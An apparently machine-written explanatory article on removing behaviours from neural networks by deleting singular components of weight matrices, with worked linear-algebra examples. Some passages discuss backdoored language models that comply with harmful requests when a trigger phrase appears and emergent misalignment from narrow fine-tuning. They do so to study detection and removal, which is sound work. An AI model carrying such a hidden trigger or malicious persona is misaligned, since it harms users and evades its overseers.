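# Removing a behaviour from a neural network by deleting one spectral direction of its weights

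## Weight matrices, directions and behaviours

Rank-one spectral editing changes a trained neural network by subtracting one simple component from one of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. The edit is meant to remove a single unwanted behaviour, such as a tendency to produce insults, a wrong answer about where a building stands, or compliance with harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appears. It needs no further training and takes a few lines of linear algebra. It works only if the behaviour is stored in one place and in a form that this subtraction can remove, which the algebra does not guarantee.

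### Reading one direction, writing another

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W to get an output vector Wx. In a large language model, one such matrix has millions of entries, and hardly any of them mean anything alone. Understanding or changing the layer therefore requires working with units larger than single entries.

That unit is the direction, a vector of length 1. To find out how far an input x extends along a direction v, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. The result, vᵀx, is zero when x is orthogonal (at right angles) to v. Two directions u and v also make a very simple matrix, uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th entry of u and the j-th entry of v. Applied to an input, it gives

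(uvᵀ)x = u(vᵀx).

So the output is u multiplied by the amount of v in the input x. Nothing else in x affects the output, which always lies on the line through u. Such a matrix has rank one. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an arbitrary matrix as a sum of this kind:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

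The input directions v are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions u. The strengths σ, or singular values, are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Each term σuvᵀ is called a singular component, and the one with the largest σ is the dominant component. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each component as a separate input-output mapping that projects the input onto v, scales the result by σ and writes it along u. Component deletion subtracts one component from the sum and leaves the others in place.

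The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) illustrates the decomposition. Its singular values are 3√5 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The dominant component has input direction (1, 1)/√2 and output direction (1, 3)/√10, and its matrix has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The weaker component has input direction (1, −1)/√2 and output direction (3, −1)/√10, and its matrix has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two matrices add up to the original. For an input of (1, −1), only the weaker component contributes to the output, because the input is orthogonal to the dominant component's input direction.

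The SVD does not fully determine the singular directions. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, as *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) notes, so the choice of "positive" end for a singular direction is a convention. Where two singular values are equal, the SVD fixes only the plane that their directions span, and any orthogonal pair in that plane is equally valid.

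Singular vectors are also easy to confuse with eigenvectors, the directions that a square matrix only rescales. The matrix above has eigenvectors (0, 1) and (1, −2)/√5. Neither is a singular vector, and they are not orthogonal.

### The matrices of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because the layers only add to it, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers wrote.

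An attention layer moves information from one token to another through several heads that work in parallel. Each head selects which earlier tokens to draw on and multiplies their residual vectors by a value matrix W_V, which projects them into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. An attention output matrix W_O then maps the result back to full size and adds it to the residual stream. Because there is no non-linear step between W_V and W_O, they can be studied as a single matrix, the product W_O W_V, called the head's OV matrix. This matrix is square and as wide as the residual stream, but its rank, and therefore its number of nonzero singular components, cannot exceed the dimension of the smaller space.

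An OV matrix is square, so it also has eigenvectors. Elhage and colleagues extended such matrices to map input tokens to output tokens, then used their eigenvalues to look for heads that copy. They warned that, because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of a token it should copy.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. Its input matrix maps the residual vector to a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times the length of the vector. A non-linear function acts on each neuron, and the output matrix writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual vector into one score per token of the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*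 (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account, including a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it. It uses row vectors, so its products are in the opposite order (xW instead of Wx).

The output directions u of the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix lie in the residual stream, as do the input directions v of the MLP input matrix. For an OV matrix, both u and v lie there. Multiplying a direction in the stream by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours, but its effect on a given prompt also depends on how much of it is present. *HeadEdit* (2026) removes a few directions from the final vector h just before the unembedding. Removing one direction v adds −α(vᵀh)W_U v to the token scores, where α is a strength setting. The pattern over the vocabulary, W_U v, is fixed, but the coefficient vᵀh varies with the prompt in both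 size and sign, so removing the same direction can lower a token's score on one prompt and raise it on another.

It makes sense to look at directions rather than single coordinates because no coordinate in the residual stream is special. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons inside an MLP layer are different because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result.

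### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a person could name and that the network represents, such as "this text is French". If each feature had its own direction, orthogonal to all others, a stream with n dimensions could hold at most n features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) hypothesised that networks hold far more by storing features in *almost* orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Because the directions are not exactly orthogonal, features interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

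*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of five features in a plane, with directions 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, measuring along feature 1's direction gives 1.31. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72° and comes entirely from feature 2.

A network can have mixed neurons without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) takes two features on orthogonal directions and rotates them by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal, and rotating them back recovers both features. An SVD can handle this code in principle because it is free to choose rotated directions. It cannot recover the five directions of the pentagon, because it yields at most two directions in a plane, and they are always orthogonal. The matrix with the five pentagon directions as its columns has two equal singular values (√2.5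 ≈ 1.58), so any orthogonal pair of output directions is as good as any other, and the decomposition does not identify the five features. The editing method depends partly on how closely real weight matrices resemble this case.

### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set, such as instructions paired with good answers. The weight difference ΔW is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before. For any input x, the fine-tuned layer outputs what the original layer did plus ΔWx.

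Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an update, ΔW = BA, which is added to W₀. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r limits the rank of ΔW. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288. When r = 1, ΔW is a single component, and subtracting it restores the original layer.

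They had hypothesised that weight changes during adaptation have a low "intrinsic rank" in general. The success of small adapters shows that a low-rank change is enough to learn many tasks, which is a weaker claim than saying that ordinary training produces one. To test the stronger claim one has to measure ΔW after full fine-tuning, and a common yardstick is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared:

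stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁².

The small matrix from earlier has a stable rank of (45 + 5)/45 ≈ 1.11, so one component dominates it. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of only (100 + 100)/100 = 2. Its largest component holds half of the sum of the squared singular values, called the "energy", and the hundred weak components together hold the other half.

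Real weight differences also have a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones, though the large ones dominate much less than in that example. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 instruction examples. Judged by the number of singular values above 1% of the largest, ΔW had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. On average, the top direction of a matrix held 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% for noise. That is clearly more than chance, but it corresponds to a stable rank of about 24, and deleting that direction leaves nearly 96% of the energy of the change. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for two versions of a 32-billion-parameter code model, where the top ten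 singular values of each layer's weight difference accounted for only 10 to 19% of the variance.

Concentration is also a poor sign that the model has learned anything in particular. The most concentrated updates Altaf measured came from training on Wikipedia text with shuffled words, where a single direction held 9% of the energy in one model and 21% in another.

### What people decompose

When someone reports having found "the direction" for a behaviour, it matters a good deal which matrix they took apart.

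Some methods decompose the weight matrix W. This requires only the fine-tuned model, and the components describe everything the layer does, with old and new abilities mixed together. Other methods decompose ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to W. They also require the model from before fine-tuning, and the directions they find describe only the change. A component of ΔW is generally not a component of W, but one can still subtract it from W.

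Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried both the raw weights and ΔW, the change made by fine-tuning, to look for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger phrase that someone has trained into a model. They monitored how strongly the model's internal vectors aligned with the top singular vectors. Using ΔW, they flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered completions. Using the raw weights, their results ranged from perfect detection on some models to near chance on others. In one case, a single direction of ΔW cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so the informative direction need not be the strongest. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also suggests that ΔW reveals more about fine-tuning than the raw weights do, in this case for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning hardly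 moved the singular vectors of CLIP's value-output matrices, while most of the top directions of ΔW matched the new subject matter, with labels such as "alpine flowers" after training on pictures of flowers. A language model judged these matches, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The remaining option is to decompose a matrix of activations or gradients. For activations, one runs the model on many prompts, records an internal vector for each, stacks these vectors as rows and applies the SVD. Subtracting the average row first makes this principal component analysis (PCA). With gradients, each row instead records how a small change in the internal vector would alter some measure of the output. Either way, the directions depend on the choice of prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan ran PCA on the activations of a backdoored model and found that it separated triggered from untriggered prompts when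 the data included 313 triggered examples, but failed with only 10. The method also returns a direction r without the paired input or output direction needed to form a component of the weight matrix, so there is no component to subtract. Editors instead use r for directional projection, which stops a weight matrix from writing along r.

### Behaviours as rates

Here, a "behaviour" is the fraction of a fixed set of prompts on which a model's output has a given property. For toxicity, this could be the share of continuations that a classifier marks as toxic. The fraction depends on the prompts and the classifier as well as the model, so a model can score zero on one set of prompts and high on another.

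Some behaviours need more than one rate to measure. A response to a trigger phrase is measured as the difference between the rate of compliance with harmful requests when the phrase is present and the rate when it is absent. For facts, Zhang and colleagues report whether an edited model gives the new answer (efficacy), whether it still does so when the question is reworded (paraphrase), and whether its answers about related subjects are unchanged (neighbourhood). An edit that does nothing gets a perfect neighbourhood score, so that score means little without the other two.

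An edit can lower the rate of the targeted behaviour, such as toxic output or repeating a false fact, by damaging the model so badly that it outputs gibberish. Editors therefore also want specificity, the degree to which an edit changes only the targeted behaviour. Measuring it requires further prompts on which the model's output should stay the same.

A singular component is part of one matrix in one layer, while a behaviour is a statistic of the whole network's output, which dozens of layers produce together. There is no general reason why one component should correspond to one behaviour, though in some networks and for some behaviours it may. The question is under what conditions deleting one direction removes one behaviour without removing others.

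## What the edit changes, exactly

One line of algebra gives the exact effect of component deletion on the output of a matrix. Let σuvᵀ be one singular component of W, and let W′ = W − σuvᵀ be the edited matrix. For any input x,

W′x = Wx − σ(vᵀx)u.

So the output changes by −σ(vᵀx)u. An input orthogonal to v therefore gives exactly the same output as before, however large σ is.

This guarantee covers the output of one matrix. Whether it extends to a behaviour depends on which inputs have a large component along v and on what the rest of the network does with u.

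### A two-by-two example

For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) has singular values 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The dominant component has input direction v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and output direction u₁ = (1, 0), so its matrix has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). The weaker component has input direction v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and output direction u₂ = (0, −1). Deleting the dominant component leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1).

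| Input | Amount of v₁ | Output before | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | √2 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| (1, 0) | 1/√2 | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

The edit removes the whole output for the input (1, 1), which lies along v₁, but doesn't change the output for (1, −1), because that input is orthogonal to v₁. The input (1, 0) lies halfway between them, and its output changes by −2√2 · (1/√2) · (1, 0) = (−2, 0).

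Most inputs in a real network are like (1, 0). A vector with thousands of entries is almost never exactly orthogonal to v, so deletion changes nearly every output at least slightly. Specificity therefore depends on how small the change is for inputs unrelated to the behaviour.

### Partial strength

An editor can also subtract α times the component, W − ασuvᵀ, which leaves it with strength (1 − α)σ. The strength setting in *HeadEdit* works the same way. Values between 0 and 1 weaken a direction, 1 removes it, and larger values reverse it. Subtracting the component twice (α = 2) returns it to full strength with the opposite sign.

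In the example, α = 0.5 gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose this was the layer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added a weight difference ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). This ΔW has a single component, √2u₁v₁ᵀ, and subtracting it from W restores the original layer. Deleting the dominant component of W removes too much, even though the editor has found exactly the right direction, because it also removes what the original layer already did with v₁.

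*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) names the two operations. A "subtraction knockout" subtracts a matrix B from a matrix A. A "projection knockout" removes from A everything that lies in the directions of B, by computing (I − UUᵀ)A(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of B. Papyan used these operations to trace the sources of outlying eigenvalues in certain matrices, not to edit networks, but the distinction also applies to editing weights. With A = W and B = ΔW, subtraction leaves rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while projection leaves rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The two operations give the same result when B is a whole singular component of A.

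### Projecting along a direction

Directional projection replaces W with (I − rrᵀ)W, where r is a direction in the output space. The new output is Wx − r(rᵀWx), which is the old output without its component along r.

If r is one of the output directions of W, say u, this is the same edit as component deletion. Because u is orthogonal to all other output directions, uᵀW = σvᵀ, and therefore

(I − uuᵀ)W = W − σuvᵀ.

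Projecting on the input side, W(I − vvᵀ), also gives W − σuvᵀ. Writing the deletion as a projection is useful for an attention head's OV matrix, which the model stores as two factors, W_O and W_V. Replacing that head's W_O with (I − uuᵀ)W_O deletes the component σuvᵀ from the product W_O W_V without changing W_V.

Editors usually get r from activations, however, and such a direction seldom coincides with a singular vector. In that case the edit subtracts rbᵀ with b = Wᵀr. This is still a rank-one matrix, but b is a mixture of the input directions of all components whose output directions are not orthogonal to r:

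b = σ₁(rᵀu₁)v₁ + σ₂(rᵀu₂)v₂ + …

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the products uᵢvⱼᵀ form an orthogonal basis for all matrices of the same shape as W. Any edit is therefore a sum of changes to the connections from each input direction vⱼ to each output direction uᵢ. For directional projection, the change to each connection is −σⱼ(rᵀuᵢ)(rᵀuⱼ). The terms with i = j weaken existing components, while the other terms connect the input direction of one component to the output direction of another, which W did not do.

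With r = (1, 1)/√2 in the example, projection along r leaves rows (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). This halves the strength of both components and creates two new connections between them. The input (1, −1), which component deletion did not affect, now gives (1, −1) instead of (0, −2), so the edit has added output along u₁ where there was none. The input (1, 1) gives (2, −2) instead of (4, 0). Only multiples of (3, −1), which are orthogonal to b, keep their old output.

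### Other rank-one edits

Component deletion and directional projection both subtract a matrix of the form abᵀ from the weights W, which changes the output for an input x from Wx to Wx − (bᵀx)a. The vector b determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, and a determines the direction of the change in the output. Neither a nor b has to be a singular vector of W.

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, computed both vectors from activations. They recorded the inputs to selected output matrices on toxic and neutral prompts and averaged them to get μ_T and μ_N. With δ = μ_T − μ_N, their edited matrix is

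W − αδμ_Tᵀ/(‖μ_T‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An input equal to μ_T has its output shifted by about −αδ. Beniwal and Singh describe neutral inputs as orthogonal to μ_T, so that they pass through unchanged.

According to the algebra, the edit leaves outputs unchanged only for inputs orthogonal to μ_T. Ignoring ε, it shifts the output for the average neutral input μ_N by −αδ times (μ_Tᵀμ_N)/‖μ_T‖². One of the two datasets consists of sentence pairs that differ mainly in toxicity, so μ_T and μ_N probably point in much the same direction. If so, neutral inputs would receive nearly the full correction. Removing b's component along μ_N would leave the output for the average neutral input unchanged, but outputs for individual neutral inputs would still change.

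The formula also requires the matrix's input and output to have the same length, because it subtracts δ, a vector in the input space, from the output. The input to an MLP output matrix is typically four times as long as its output, so the edit needs a further step there, such as using Wδ in place of δ.

### Deleting an eigenvector

Eigenvectors raise the question of matching spaces more directly. A right eigenvector r satisfies Wr = λr, where the number λ is its eigenvalue, and a left eigenvector l satisfies lᵀW = λlᵀ. The eigenvector edit is

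W′ = W − λrlᵀ/(lᵀr).

The edited matrix W′ = W − λrlᵀ maps r to zero, since W′r = λr − λr. It preserves every eigenvector s whose eigenvalue μ differs from λ. This is because lᵀWs equals both λlᵀs and μlᵀs, so lᵀs must be zero and the subtracted term maps s to zero. *An iterative method to compute the sign function of a non-Hermitian matrix* (2007) states this orthogonality and notes that the product of a right and a left eigenvector, scaled so that lᵀr = 1, is an *oblique* projector. It projects onto r, but generally not at right angles.

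This operation is usually called Hotelling's deflation. *Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (2024) attributes it to a 1980 work by Meirovitch and contrasts it with Wielandt's deflation, which needs only the right eigenvector. Wielandt's deflation subtracts λrzᵀ, where z can be any vector with zᵀr = 1. Like Hotelling's, it changes λ to zero and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged. However, as *Algebraic Multilevel Methods for Markov Chains* (2017) explains, it preserves those eigenvalues' left eigenvectors but generally changes their right ones.

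Power iteration can find r by multiplying a vector by W repeatedly until its direction settles. The same procedure on Wᵀ finds l. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds both vectors this way, scales l so that lᵀr = 1, subtracts λrlᵀ and repeats. This algorithm is for matrices with real eigenvalues, and the paper gives a separate one for complex eigenvalues.

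The two-by-two matrix W needs that separate routine because its eigenvalues, (3 ± i√7)/2, are complex. W moves every nonzero real input off its original line, so it has no real eigenvector to delete. It still has singular components. Subtracting the parts of W associated with both complex eigenvectors would give a real result, but in two dimensions that would remove the whole matrix.

The table compares the edits on the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) from the introduction to the SVD. Its largest eigenvalue is 5, with right eigenvector r = (0, 1) and left eigenvector l = (2, 1). "Size" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The original matrix has size 7.07 and maps (1, 0) to (3, 4).

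| Edit | Rows that remain | Size of the remainder | Output for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion of the dominant component | (1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | 2.24 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Directional projection along r | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 3.00 | (3, 0) |
| Wielandt's deflation with z = r | (3, 0), (4, 0) | 5.00 | (3, 4) |
| Hotelling's deflation | (3, 0), (−6, 0) | 6.71 | (3, −6) |

Hotelling's deflation subtracts a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (10, 5), whose size of 11.18 exceeds that of the original. The vectors l and r point in rather different directions, so lᵀr is small compared with their lengths, and dividing by it makes the subtracted matrix large. The input (1, 0) is orthogonal to r, yet the edit changes the second entry of its output from 4 to −6. The left eigenvector l determines which inputs the edit affects, so they can't be identified from r alone.

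The equation Wr = λr compares an output with an input, so it is meaningful only if both lie in the same space. An OV matrix meets this condition because it reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. MLP matrices are rectangular, so they have no eigenvectors. Even a square matrix can fail the condition, because it can connect two unrelated spaces in which the order of the entries is arbitrary. For example, swapping the two rows of W only relabels its outputs, but it changes the eigenvalues from complex numbers to 2.56 and −1.56. The singular values and input directions stay the same, and the two entries of each output direction are swapped.

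### When "eigenvector" means singular vector

Many edits called eigenvector edits use the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix rather than those of W. The input directions v of any W are eigenvectors of WᵀW, and the output directions u are eigenvectors of WWᵀ, both with eigenvalue σ². In the example, WᵀW has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), with eigenvalues 8 and 2, and (1, 1)/√2 is the eigenvector for 8. Removing the top eigenvector of WᵀW from the input side of W is therefore component deletion.

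Other edits start from the covariance matrix of activations, whose eigenvectors are the directions that PCA finds. Because this matrix is symmetric, its left and right eigenvectors coincide, and Hotelling's deflation simplifies to subtracting λvvᵀ. *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis* (2023) analyses the procedure of finding the top eigenvector, subtracting its part of the matrix and repeating, when each eigenvector is only approximate. This deflation changes the covariance matrix but not the network, so editing the network still requires using the resulting direction in a projection.

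Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, computed what is now called the SVD from such a symmetric product. They noted that the singular values and eigenvalues of a general square matrix have no simple relation, and that a rectangular matrix has no eigenvalues. Their main result is that keeping the r largest components of a matrix and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank r. The squared distance between the original matrix and this approximation is the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped components.

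With r = 1, the theorem explains the third column of the table. The dominant component is the rank-one matrix closest to W, so subtracting any other rank-one matrix leaves a remainder at least as large. Deleting the dominant component is therefore the most drastic single deletion by this measure. Compressing a matrix does the opposite, dropping the smallest components.

The theorem is about approximation, and Eckart and Young treated the meaning of the components as a separate question. Their matrices held many people's scores on many tests, and they asked whether the components could represent independent abilities. A close fit to one table of scores was not enough, but they considered this interpretation appropriate if two different groups given the same tests produced the same test directions.

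### A large singular value can have a small effect

A singular value measures the size of the response to an input of length 1 along v, whether or not such inputs ever occur. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) restates the Eckart–Young theorem and then notes that a minimal error in the weights does not directly mean a minimal error in the outputs.

The correct measure follows from the change −σ(vᵀx)u. Since u has length 1, its squared length is σ²(vᵀx)², and its average over the real inputs is

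mean squared change = σ²vᵀCv,

where C, the second-moment matrix, is the average of xxᵀ. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, give a formula for any edited matrix W′. The total squared change over a set of inputs is tr((W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries and C is a sum over the inputs instead of an average. Putting σuvᵀ in place of W − W′ gives the expression above, apart from that difference in scale.

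Suppose the inputs to the two-by-two matrix have mean zero, with variance 0.01 along v₁, variance 1 along v₂ and no correlation. Deleting the dominant component then causes a mean squared change of 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 in the output. Deleting the weaker one causes a change of 2 × 1 = 2, which is 25 times as much. The weaker component has more effect here because the inputs vary much more along v₂ than along v₁, which outweighs the matrix's stronger amplification along v₁.

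vᵀCv also includes any constant offset in vᵀx, because it equals the variance of vᵀx plus the square of its mean. If vᵀx were 5 for every input, the component would add the same vector 5σu to every output. It would not help distinguish one input from another, but deleting it would still shift every output. Adding the constant vector σmu to the output after the deletion, where m is the mean of vᵀx, can correct this shift, so that the edit removes only the variation around the mean.

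Work on compressing language models shows that singular values can be a very poor guide to how much damage an edit will do. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cut 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters by dropping the smallest singular components of its matrices. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to 20,061, making the model useless. When they took the inputs into account, it rose only to 7.94. Plain truncation did less damage to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, giving a perplexity of 11.27. These edits removed many components from many matrices, so they do not indicate what a single deletion would do.

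Rough corrections for the inputs may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an earlier method rescales the matrix by the average size of each input entry, but dropping a singular value of 0.1 still produces a larger error (1.1) than dropping one of 0.9 (0.7).

Their remedy is to find a matrix S with SSᵀ = C and decompose WS instead of W. Dropping one component of WS and then undoing the multiplication by S changes the outputs by exactly that component's singular value, measured as a root mean square if C is an average. In the example, the singular values of WS are 0.28 for the component along v₁ and 1.41 for the one along v₂, the reverse of their order in W. The resulting edit to W still has rank one, but it generally doesn't remove a singular component of W.

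Changing a layer's outputs does not necessarily change the model's behaviour, so Abbasi and colleagues also estimate how removing a component would affect the model's loss, which is its error on a set of sample texts. For a component of W, the estimate is −σuᵀGv, where G measures how the loss responds to a small change in each entry of W. The estimate is sometimes negative, which means that removing the component should improve the model.

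The same expression works for any smoothly varying score, such as the score of an insulting word, so an editor could use it to rank components by their predicted effect on a behaviour. But it is a linear estimate, so it is reliable only for small changes. Abbasi and colleagues remove components starting with the smallest in each matrix. Deleting a dominant component can be a large change, and the estimate may then be far off.

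### Both ends of a direction

Deletion removes the effect of negative amounts of v as well as positive ones. In the example, W maps (1, 1) to (4, 0) and (−1, −1) to (−4, 0), and after deletion both map to (0, 0). In a language model, one end of a component might favour words about fire and the other words about ice. Someone who deletes a component because its positive end promotes insults also removes whatever its negative end did.

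No change to a matrix can remove its response to x while keeping its response to −x, because a matrix always maps −x to the negative of its output for x. A different rank-one edit therefore doesn't help, and flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the component unchanged.

Removing only one side requires a non-linear step, such as subtracting σ·max(0, vᵀx)u from the output. An editor could do this to the activations while the model runs. An extra MLP neuron with input weights v and output weights −σu could also do it, if the MLP layer takes the same input vector as the matrix, writes to the same stream, and uses max(0, ·) as its non-linear function.

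None of this is necessary if vᵀx is positive or near zero for practically every real input, because deleting the negative end then has almost no effect. Recording vᵀx over a varied set of prompts is enough to check this. The set must include prompts unrelated to the behaviour, because prompts chosen to trigger it may show only one end.

### One matrix among many

A weight edit is equivalent to an activation edit at the same place. Multiplying by (I − rrᵀ)W is the same as multiplying by W and then removing r from the output. Multiplying by W(I − vvᵀ) is the same as removing v from the input and then multiplying by W. *HeadEdit* describes its edit both as a projection of the final vector and as a low-rank change to the unembedding matrix, but never stores the changed matrix.

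Its edit therefore applies only at chosen positions in the text, whereas a stored weight edit applies to every token of every prompt but adds no computation when the model runs. If the layer adds a bias (a constant vector) after multiplying by W, removing r from the layer's complete output also removes any component the bias has along r, while editing W does not.

In a transformer, the equivalence holds only for the edited matrix. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so projecting r out of one output matrix removes only that matrix's contribution along r. Removing r from the stream itself removes all contributions along r up to that point, but later layers can add r back.

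Keeping r out of the stream entirely by editing weights requires projecting r out of every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. A 32-layer model has 64 such output matrices, plus the embedding matrix that supplies the starting vectors. Deleting a component from a single matrix is a much narrower edit.

To find the layers involved in toxic output, Beniwal and Singh looked for those where toxic prompts produced much larger gradients than neutral ones. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they list five attention layers and five MLP layers, all near the start of the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, they list the attention and MLP layers numbered 19 to 23. Each model's list has five layers of each type, probably because the number was preset, and a large gradient does not prove that a layer causes the behaviour. Still, if the lists are roughly right, an edit to one matrix would leave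 several others that contribute to toxic output.

Contributions to the stream add up, but behaviour may not change in proportion to their total. Suppose three matrices each add 2 along r, for a total of 6, and the model produces an insult whenever the total exceeds 3. Deleting one contribution leaves 4, so the model insults people as often as before. Deleting a second leaves 2, and the insults stop. A component may therefore contribute to a behaviour even if deleting it has no visible effect.

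## When a behaviour would lie along one dominant direction

Narrow fine-tuning might make a behaviour correspond to one singular component, though the algebra does not require it. If thousands of training examples share a property, such as an insulting tone, each changes the weights in a partly similar way, and the similar parts of these changes add up in the weight difference ΔW.

### Why similar examples add up

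Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx for one token, and let δ be the vector whose i-th entry is the change in the loss per unit change in yᵢ. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount ε raises yᵢ by εxⱼ, which changes the loss by εδᵢxⱼ. Entry (i, j) of the gradient is therefore δᵢxⱼ, so the gradient is the outer product δxᵀ.

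For a single token, a training step subtracts ηδxᵀ from the weights W, where η is the learning rate. This is a rank-one edit W − abᵀ with a = ηδ and b = x. The gradient for a text of n tokens is the sum of n products δxᵀ, one per token, so its rank is at most n, as *Backward Lens* (2024) proves.

The sum can have a much lower rank than that. If ten trigger phrases have different inputs x₁ to x₁₀ but the same error vector δ, their gradients add up to δ(x₁ + … + x₁₀)ᵀ, which has rank one. If the ten triggers have unrelated responses, representing the sum generally takes ten components.

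Real examples share only part of their gradient. Suppose each gradient consists of a shared outer product of size 0.1 and an unrelated part of size 1, and the unrelated parts average to zero. The sum of the shared parts grows in proportion to the number of examples N, while the unrelated parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N. After 100 examples, both sums are about 10. After 10,000, the shared sum is 1,000 and the unrelated sum is about 100. The unrelated sum is also spread over many directions, so the shared part stands out even more in the singular values.

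Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They treat ΔW as proportional to the sum of all examples' gradients and split each gradient into two parts. The part for the unintended factor, such as a malicious persona, is αᵢu_S v_Sᵀ, with fixed directions and a positive strength αᵢ that varies between examples. The part for the task has a mean μ_T, with r_T roughly equal singular values, plus independent noise of typical size τ. The top singular vectors u₁ and v₁ of ΔW then satisfy

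|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − (a term proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N)),

where ᾱ is the average of the αᵢ. More examples shrink the last term but not the middle one. If the task mean is a quarter of the size of the shared factor and has 25 singular values, the bound for large N is 1 − 2 · 0.25/5 = 0.9.

The theorem requires ᾱ to be much larger than ‖μ_T‖, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model assigns a malicious persona low probability, so examples with that persona produce large gradients, while the coding task produces smaller ones because the model can already write code. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when it was presented as teaching material. This shows that the framing matters, but not that the persona's gradients are larger than the task's.

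Even where the theorem applies, the dominant component reflects whatever the examples have most strongly in common. If all the insulting answers in a training set are also short, the component may combine insults with brevity, and deleting it would then change both.

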